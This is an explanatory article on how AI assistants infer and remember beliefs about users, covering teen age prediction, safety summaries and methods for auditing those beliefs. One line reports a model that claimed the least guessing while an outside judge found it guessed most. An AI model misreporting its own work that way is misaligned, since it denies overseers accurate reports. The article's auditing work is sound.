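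Outside tests can look for the missing errors. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, reports that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from AI companies. It can't estimate an error rate from these accounts because they may lack the months of ordinary use that the system relies on. But few adults have a reason to claim to be 13, and it is hard to see how a system that defaults to safety when unsure could disregard the claim.

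### The case for remembering warning signs

Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he sees no reason to go on. A week later, in a new conversation, he asks about the dose of a sleeping pill. If 1% of people who ask that question are at risk of suicide, and those at risk are 50 times as likely as the others to have sent his earlier message, the probability that he is at risk is about 34%. An assistant with no memory of the first conversation has only the 1% estimate, and will probably answer him as it would anyone else.

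OpenAI introduced *safety summaries* for such cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time. They are separate from ordinary personalization.

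In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The company gives no starting rates, so it isn't clear how many unsafe responses remain. The test conversations were designed to be difficult and involved real danger, so the results show that the notes help when suspicion is justified but give little evidence about users suspected by mistake.

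The notes' accuracy matters more for those users. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. That average is consistent with a minor flaw in two thirds of the notes or, if the scale starts at 1, with the lowest score for one in six and perfect scores for the rest. The difference matters a great deal when a note suggests that someone may hurt people.

OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for most users, but those who are wrongly suspected are probably too few to affect the average.

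The same problem arises with businesses that build on these models, since some don't let the AI company keep their data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or replies. This signal reveals less about innocent users than the logs that, according to the headline, Anthropic requires. But a reviewer who sees only the signal can't tell whether a user is writing a novel or planning harm, and would have to ask the business for the text.

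### When a single statement should be enough

A system that waits for evidence to accumulate can also wait too long. ChatGPT can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's. The Youth AI Safety Institute set up more than a dozen new linked accounts on which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversation on sensitive topics. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that, in the same tests, one tester posing as a 13-year-old said she had cut herself before and wanted to go deeper, and others continued their conversations for up to an hour.

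The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager says. It didn't see the alert system, so other explanations are possible, such as a rule that treats new accounts differently. Waiting for more history would make sense when the signal is ambiguous, like sad song lyrics or a question about a sleeping pill. But a teenager who announces a plan to end her life has given strong enough evidence to act on at once, even if few teenagers have such plans. False alerts can also do harm, since a teenager may stop confiding in anyone or may have a parent who reacts badly. That harm would have to be very large to outweigh the harm of missing a suicide plan.

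### The case for forgetting them

The main argument against remembering is that a suspicion can persist after the reasons for it are gone. Crises pass, and people who were furious in March may have calmed down by April. If a harmful intention has a 30% chance of ending each month, a 50% probability that the user has one should fall to about 6% after six months without new evidence. Ordinary conversations in the meantime should lower it further. But an undated note that reads *may intend to harm someone* stays as alarming as on the day the software wrote it.

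An assistant's suspicion can also lead users to behave in ways that seem to confirm it. If the assistant distrusts the novelist, it gives her guarded answers. She rewords her questions to get fuller ones, and the rewording looks like an attempt to evade the safeguards. Ana's answers were subject to the same kind of lock-in, but she could have asked for more detail at any time. The novelist doesn't know why the answers are guarded, because OpenAI's announcement describes no way for users to read or dispute a safety summary. Switching memory off may not help, since that setting doesn't stop all use of context for safety.

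Remembering distress may discourage people from talking about it. Someone who tells an assistant about one bad night and then gets crisis-line numbers with every question about medicine might decide never to mention his feelings again, which would leave the assistant with fewer signs of any later distress.

Letting notes about users expire answers part of this objection. A note about acute distress could lapse after some weeks unless the user shows new signs, while a note about a detailed plan against a named person might justify a longer period. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on how long ChatGPT should take earlier context into account, which is sensible, but users can't judge that period unless they know it. A fixed period will also be wrong for some people, including those whose distress returns each year on an anniversary.

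### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to assume

Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, that explains how Claude should behave. By default, Claude should treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. If there are signs that the user is a minor, it should lean towards answers suitable for a minor, but it shouldn't assume a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information.

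OpenAI's age prediction relies on indirect information, such as the topics a user discusses and the times of day they are active. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and up, whereas Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. If Anthropic's rule keeps most minors out, the base rate of minors is lower on Claude, so a user who makes an ambiguous remark about homework should be less likely to be a minor there than on ChatGPT. OpenAI also attaches its prediction to the account, so a mistake lasts until someone corrects it. Claude can be just as wrong when it judges a user's age within one conversation, but that judgment may not carry over to the next.

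Claude's constitution says that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. It lets Claude say more about maximum doses of a medicine when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while keeping in mind that people sometimes pretend to be one. It also recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are harmless enough to answer even if most senders mean harm. This approach takes account of how common bad intent is without accusing anyone, because everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer.

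The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, adds a subsection on context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. In the summary given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should use a person's history to adjust, but shouldn't overgeneralize from it or let it override the details of a request. Mowshowitz also quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If GPT predicts that a user will regret an angry email, it can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as her decision.

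That warning concerns a user's wishes, and applying it to suspicions about her is a further step. The constitution addresses suspicion more directly. It treats assuming bad intent on thin evidence as a fault, and clearly stated bad intent as a reason to refuse help that Claude would otherwise give. Few people would disagree with either principle, but the novelist's two questions fall between them, and the answer depends on how much a model infers from the second question beyond the first. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Actual behavior may also differ from the principles. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

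### Human review and appeal

A person who reads the conversations can often see what a classifier misses, such as that two questions about poison concern the same fictional coroner. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how the company sends conversations to a small team, which can ban accounts, when a user seems to be planning to harm others. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to name someone the company may notify after automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern about self-harm. Users choose the contact in advance, which avoids some objections to acting on suspicions they can't see.

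Reviewers would have to check many innocent people to find the few who intend harm. With a billion users and the figures in the table, a single signal would flag about 5 million people, of whom 50,000 intend harm. Checking each of them once, at ten minutes per person, would take more than 450 reviewers a full year. Requiring two independent signals would cut the number flagged to 50,000, half of whom intend harm, but would miss 75,000 of the 100,000 users who do. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group with this task can't keep up. Late review may not prevent the harm, and it leaves innocent users under suspicion for longer.

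It is harder to appeal a judgment about intentions than one about age. Ana can prove she is an adult by showing an ID, but the novelist has no document that would prove she doesn't plan to poison anyone. Even her manuscript is weak evidence, since someone planning a murder could have an assistant write a convincing one in minutes. She could still challenge the evidence against her by pointing out that a note misquotes her or counts one book as several warnings.

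To do that, she would have to know what the note contains. Telling users why the software flagged them could help dangerous people avoid detection, but a company could reduce that risk by identifying the conversation and the restriction it led to, without revealing how its classifier works. The novelist would probably need only the date of the conversation to explain that it was about chapter twelve.

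## How to audit an assistant's beliefs about a user

An audit starts by finding out what the assistant has concluded about the user. The user needs this information too before she can dispute any of it. The auditor still has to check whether each belief is true, whether the assistant holds it with the right confidence, and whether anything the user does will change it.

| What the audit must establish | How to test it |
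|---|---|
| What the assistant believes | Read its notes, request the stored data, examine the model's internal state, compare its answers with those of an assistant without memory |
| Whether the belief is true | Check facts with the user, and check preferences by letting her compare answers |
| Whether confidence matches accuracy | Collect predictions with probabilities and score them against what happens |
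| Whether evidence moves the belief | Reorder the evidence, retest the same person, plant a life change |
| Whether correction works | Retract or delete a statement, then compare with an assistant that never received it |

An assistant can do well on one row and badly on another. If its notes about Ana were all correct today but it ignored every correction, nobody would notice the problem until something about her changed.

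### Reading the notes

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, worked on this problem long before assistants like ChatGPT existed. Kay calls a user model *scrutable* if people can examine it. *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency* defines scrutability as a user's ability to question their user model to understand how the system behaves. The title of Kay and Kummerfeld's *Creating personalized systems that people can scrutinize and control* (2012) adds that a user who finds a mistake should be able to do something about it.

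In ERCIM's *Human Computer Interaction*, Kay describes a way to store user models so that the software can explain what it believes about someone, the sources of that belief, and how it interpreted them. Ana's page would show *prefers short answers*, the dates of her requests, and the rule that turned five requests into a preference. She could object to the rule without denying that she made the requests.

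Today's memory pages support only part of an audit. Where the control is available, ChatGPT users can mark a source listed under a reply as relevant or not relevant. But a saved memory may have no effect on replies. *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (Joshi, 2025) reports that when Joshi asked ChatGPT what it knew about Joshi's personal life, its summary only partly matched the saved memories. Joshi also told it repeatedly to ask reflective questions one at a time. ChatGPT saved several versions of that preference but still didn't follow it reliably. Both happened before the current memory system, but they show why an auditor has to check replies as well as saved memories.

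European data protection law gives people another way to audit an assistant's beliefs about them. It entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and to the correction of errors in it. Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT records that 80 people had obtained this way. The copy can include the conversation around each note, so an auditor can check whether the user ever said what is written in the note.

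*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) suggests that regulators could require memory that users can inspect and edit, and could stop companies from hiding the controls deep in a settings menu. That would help users find the assistant's notes about them, but it wouldn't make the notes complete.

### Reading the model's internal state

Some of what the notes leave out may be readable from the model's internal state. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype called TalkTuner, which showed users the model's current estimate of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The estimates appeared in a panel next to the chat window, with a percentage for each.

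The model was a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The researchers had language models play users with known attributes, then added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to each conversation. They trained the probes on Llama 2's internal activity at that point. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on held-out role-played conversations.

Users could also set an attribute by hand, and the software would push the model's internal activity toward that value. Setting the user's status to low made the chatbot claim that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. When a participant used the same setting to plan a ten-day trip to the Maldives, the chatbot planned an eight-day trip.

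Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tested the dashboard. After six turns, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man who asked what to wear to a party got suggestions for dresses while the dashboard classified him as female. The classification was wrong, but it accurately showed what the model believed about him, which is what an audit of beliefs needs to measure.

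The high probe scores on role-played conversations are weaker evidence than they look that the model represents its users internally. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained simple classifiers on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using a language model. The classifiers were right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The role-played users had been written to reveal their attributes, so the answers were already in the text. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out internal representations of users. The flights to Hawaii are better evidence, since changing the model's internal activity changed its answer, but they don't show that the model relied on the same pattern before the intervention.

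Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, start from the model's own answers instead of assigned attributes. They show a model a conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability it gives each option. They then compress its internal state $h$ into 128 numbers and add these to the internal state $h'$ of a second copy, which hasn't seen the conversation:

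$$v = A\,h, \qquad h'_{\text{new}} = h' + B\,v$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the second copy gives nearly the same answers about the user as the first. The 128 numbers in $v$ are then a compact record of what the model would answer about this person, and a researcher can change them to see the effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing them flipped the model's answer about the chosen attribute in 78% of tests, compared with 21% when the researchers steered with the uncompressed internal state and 13% for a random push. Changing $v$ also flipped answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so a user who corrected her age this way might unknowingly change what the model assumes about her education.

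An auditor who uses a probe should at least test it on the kind of conversation it will be used for. In the same study, probes trained on messages with explicit cues about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72 on such conversations. These scores measure agreement with the model's multiple-choice answers, which may be a poor guide to what affects its behavior.

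*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a method that needs no labelled users because it trains on ordinary text. The method compresses a model's internal activity into a small set of concepts, from which a second model learns to answer questions about the first. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes an interface called Latent Mirror that would show users similar information. Someone who wonders why her assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walks could use it to trace the suggestions to a belief about her and change that belief. The interface is still an idea, and all of these methods need access to the model's internals, which users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini don't have.

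A display like this also creates a privacy risk. If it shows that the assistant chose her recipes because it believes she has a heart condition, anyone looking at her screen could learn that too. Five of TalkTuner's 19 participants said that seeing the model's guesses was uncomfortable, although one said she would rather see and adjust them than have them hidden.

### Scoring the assistant's confidence

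Most notes have no probability attached, so an auditor has to ask the assistant for one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. It posed the same problems to models through 16 kinds of prompt, some asking for judgments and others for decisions. For the most capable models, a single hidden number per case was enough to predict the responses well, and the models' stated probabilities measured that number fairly well. The result may not fully carry over to Ana's taste, which can't be evaluated with the mathematical precision those problems allowed.

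The claims must be ones that events can prove wrong. "Ana is a practical person" can't be scored, but "Ana will choose the longer of these two answers about her contract" can. Suppose the assistant makes 50 predictions of this kind:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

The assistant is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident above that. The *Brier score* summarizes the whole table in one number. For $N$ predictions with stated probabilities $p_i$, and outcomes $o_i$ that are 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't, it is

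$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0. In the first row, six predictions came true and add $0.4^2 = 0.16$ each, while four failed and add $0.6^2 = 0.36$ each, for a total of 2.40. The second row adds 12 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.64 = 5.60. The third adds 15 × 0.0025 + 5 × 0.9025 = 4.55, nearly all of it from five confident mistakes. The score is the sum of the rows divided by the number of predictions, 12.55/50, or 0.251.

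That is slightly worse than the 0.25 the assistant would have scored by answering 50% every time. The assistant does have some information about Ana, since the predictions it was most confident in came true most often. If it had given the shares in the last column as its probabilities, it would have scored 0.219. Overconfidence added the other 0.032 to its score.

Good calibration isn't enough by itself. An assistant that gave every prediction a 66% chance would match the overall share that came true and score 0.224, but it couldn't tell Ana's likely choices from her unlikely ones. An auditor should therefore report the table along with the score.

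Fifty predictions can reveal serious overconfidence. If the claims in the last row were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, 15 or fewer would come true less than 1% of the time. But predictions about one person are often related, since a single wrong belief about Ana's job could make five of them wrong.

Auditors also have to base the score on outcomes rather than on the assistant's opinion of its own work. In the MirageBench test, an outside judge found the most guessing in the model that reported the least.

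### Testing whether evidence moves a belief

To run behavioral tests, an auditor only needs to be able to send messages and read answers. Because answers can vary even when nothing has changed, the auditor should measure that variation by running every question at least twice under identical conditions, as Bakshi and colleagues did in their audit of financial advice. They point out that comparing answers this way also doesn't require the auditor to know what the right advice is.

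To test the effect of order, the auditor opens two new accounts and gives both the same ten conversations, reversing the order for one account. The conversations should concern lasting facts or tastes and contain no dates, so that their order shouldn't matter. The auditor then asks both accounts the same questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues used shuffled evidence to test a model within one conversation. Running the test across conversations also checks the software that writes and merges the notes.

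A retest can follow the design of the financial advice audit. The auditor asks one person the same question on two occasions, such as how much detail she wants on a scale from 0 to 10, then sets up two accounts with identical histories except that each contains a different one of her answers. Suppose Ana answers 4 in March and 6 in July. If the assistant's replies are twice as long for the account with the 6, it is treating ordinary variation as a change of taste.

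To test whether an assistant updates its beliefs when a user's life changes, the auditor can have a test account mention a new job or a broken leg, wait, and then ask for something the change should affect, without mentioning the change again. HorizonBench and STALE work roughly like this. The auditor should plant as many decoys as real changes, such as a weekend in Portland for every move to Portland, and count the errors on each separately.

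The most useful test for an ordinary user is to compare the assistant that remembers her with one that doesn't. One participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) did something similar out of frustration, because the assistant kept changing code to fit the first requirement it had been given. The participant had to "start a completely new environment."

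ChatGPT's temporary chats allow a cleaner comparison. According to OpenAI, a user can choose before starting one whether it draws on existing memories, and temporary chats never create or update memories. Ana could therefore ask about her lease in one temporary chat with memory and another without, and neither would change the memories she is testing. The chat without memory also ignores custom instructions and plugins, so she would have to clear those first to isolate the effect of memory. A difference between the answers would show that memory matters to her question, but not which answer is better.

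### Testing whether a correction works

Researchers have already tested how recommender systems respond to correction. In 2022, Mozilla's *Does this button work?* examined YouTube's controls for unwanted videos, using data from 22,722 volunteers. A browser plug-in added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Clicking it sent YouTube one of four official signals, depending on the volunteer's group. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* adds that the button did nothing for a control group. The researchers counted later recommendations that resembled the rejected video.

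On YouTube, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. These figures are relative to a control group, without which any natural drift in the recommendations would have looked like an effect of the buttons.

A test with simulated viewers gave a very different result. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), automated accounts watched videos on one topic until it took up more of their home pages. The accounts then clicked "Not interested" repeatedly, which removed an average of 88% of the recommendations on that topic.

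Both figures may be right. The automated accounts had a simple history and used one control persistently, while Mozilla's volunteers had long histories and went on watching YouTube as usual. The study with automated accounts also counted videos on a topic, while Mozilla's counted videos resembling a rejected one. The 88% is closer to the button's effect under good conditions, and the 11% is closer to its effect in ordinary use. Also, 44% of the people Liu and colleagues surveyed didn't know the button existed.

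A fact can also survive in several places, so an auditor who deletes a saved memory and sees it disappear can't conclude that the fact is gone. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Changes can take time to spread, and the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

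*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of failed deletion in three products. A user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it reappeared in the next exchange. Microsoft Copilot used a fact that the user had removed from its saved memories, because the fact was still in the chat history. In Gemini, a user deleted the messages that mentioned living in Paris, but other replies in the conversation still revealed the location. These are single cases, so they show that deletion can fail but not how often it does.

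Ohrimenko proposes a strict standard. Deleting a message $m$ should also delete every reply that the model wrote with $m$ in view, every reply it wrote with those in view, and so on:

$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m'} \text{Dep}(m')$$

where $m'$ runs over the replies that had $m$ in their context. This works well for a fact that came up twice. It would be drastic for the note about Ana's taste for short answers, which the software may have loaded into every conversation since March. Deleting everything that might depend on it would remove most of her history.

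Auditors can test whether deleted information still affects an assistant's answers. In *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026), one copy of an assistant receives a secret code and writes a summary of its records, and then the original record is deleted. A matched copy goes through the same steps with a harmless message in place of the code. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, revealed the deleted code in about two thirds of cases, while copies that had never received the code did not produce it in any.

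The summaries in this test copied the original text word for word, which guaranteed that a copy would survive, so the result isn't an estimate for real products. Even when only separate parts of the code remained, along with a public rule for joining them, three small models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Rebuilding every summary that had drawn on the deleted record reduced recovery to zero, but this required a complete list of each summary's sources. Saleh and colleagues also found replies that contained the code but were counted as failures because the model had put it in the wrong field. An auditor should therefore read the replies before reporting that a deletion worked.

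An assistant's silence about a fact doesn't prove that the fact was deleted, either. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed an exchange's entries from an experimental memory attached to the open model Gemma 3. The model then disclosed fewer deleted answers than when it was only told to forget. But a specially designed attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, probably because the exchange had influenced the remaining entries.

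To test a retraction, an auditor gives the assistant a piece of information on one account, retracts it, and compares the assistant's answers with those on an account where the information was never given. The auditor should include indirect questions and repeat all the questions after more than 30 days. Ana might want the information corrected rather than deleted. If she tells the assistant that she wanted brevity only for the catalogue, a successful correction would give her full answers in July and short ones before her next deadline.

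### A plan for Ana's assistant

A complete audit of Ana's assistant needs both Ana and invented users. Only Ana can judge which answers suit her, but nobody can repeat her March without the deadline to see what would have changed. With invented users, the auditor knows their true traits and can change one trait or circumstance at a time. *MemAudit* (2026) uses synthetic users with hidden traits for this reason, but acknowledges that its controlled conversations don't fully simulate how people use an assistant.

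Ana's half of the audit uses 60 questions from her past conversations, excluding the week of the deadline. She randomly selects 20 about logistics, 20 about her work and 20 about contracts, money or health. She asks each question in two temporary chats with memory and two without, which gives 240 answers. She repeats the questions to measure how much answer length varies by chance. In a separate temporary chat with memory, the assistant also states the probability that she will choose the longer of two answers to each question, giving 60 predictions for a Brier score.

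For each question, the user then compares two answers, one written with the assistant's memory of her and one without, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the one she prefers. She can't object to an omission she doesn't know about, so after she has chosen, she gets a checklist that someone who knows the subject prepared before anyone saw the answers. For a question about a lease, it would list items such as the notice period, the deposit and repairs. She marks what each answer left out and chooses again. The number of choices she reverses measures how much her ordinary feedback would have missed.

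With 60 comparisons, the margin of error on her overall preference is about 13 percentage points. For the 20 serious questions, it is about 22 points, so only a large difference would be convincing. If she had no preference, her chance of picking the full-length answer at least 15 times out of 20 would be only about 2%.

The other half uses 40 test accounts, which a researcher or the company would have to run. All of them hold the same 30 ordinary conversations over five months, with these differences:

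| Ten accounts each | What is different | What a correct reasoner would do after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No requests for brevity | Answer at normal length |
| Hurried week | Five requests in the week of a deadline | Answer at nearly normal length |
| Spread out | Five requests, one a month | Answer more briefly |
| Corrected | As in the hurried week, then a statement that brevity was only for the deadline | Answer at normal length, and briefly at the next deadline |

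Each account then gets the same 20 questions, including the one about the lease, in temporary chats with memory. The auditor records the length of each answer and any checklist items it leaves out, then compares account averages, because answers that draw on the same note aren't independent. If account averages typically vary by 15% around their group's mean, ten accounts per group give a margin of about 14% on the difference between two groups, so a 20% difference would be clear. If the averages vary by more than 15%, the audit needs more accounts.

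Shorter answers in the hurried-week accounts would show that the assistant had over-learned from the deadline, but not that the belief was locked in. To test for that, the auditor asks for a fuller explanation from each hurried-week and baseline account once a week for six weeks, on unrelated subjects. If each request has a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the earlier example, six of them should lower even a 99% belief in the preference to 12%. The auditor then repeats the 20 questions and counts the belief as locked in if answers in the hurried-week accounts are still at least 20% shorter than those in the baseline accounts.

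Lock-in also includes beliefs that the assistant should have tested but didn't. If the assistant gave shorter answers in the hurried-week accounts throughout the five months, and never tried a long answer, offered more detail or asked the user, its belief was locked in, even if it changes once the requests for detail begin. If the assistant had been offering more detail all along and its answers return to normal after two or three requests, that is a slow correction rather than lock-in. And if the real Ana still prefers the short answers after seeing what they leave out, the belief is right about her.

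The auditor should write down these thresholds before collecting any answers, because it would be easy to choose flattering ones afterward. The test accounts contain no real person's data, so the auditor can publish their conversations in full. Ana's half of the audit is more sensitive, because a complete list of an assistant's beliefs about her reveals more than most of her conversations do. She can keep the answers on her own computer, share only the counts, and delete any exported data when she is done.

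Ana wouldn't have to wait for the test accounts. If she had run her half of the checklist in July, she would have found the missing notice period four months before she learned of it from her landlord's letter.
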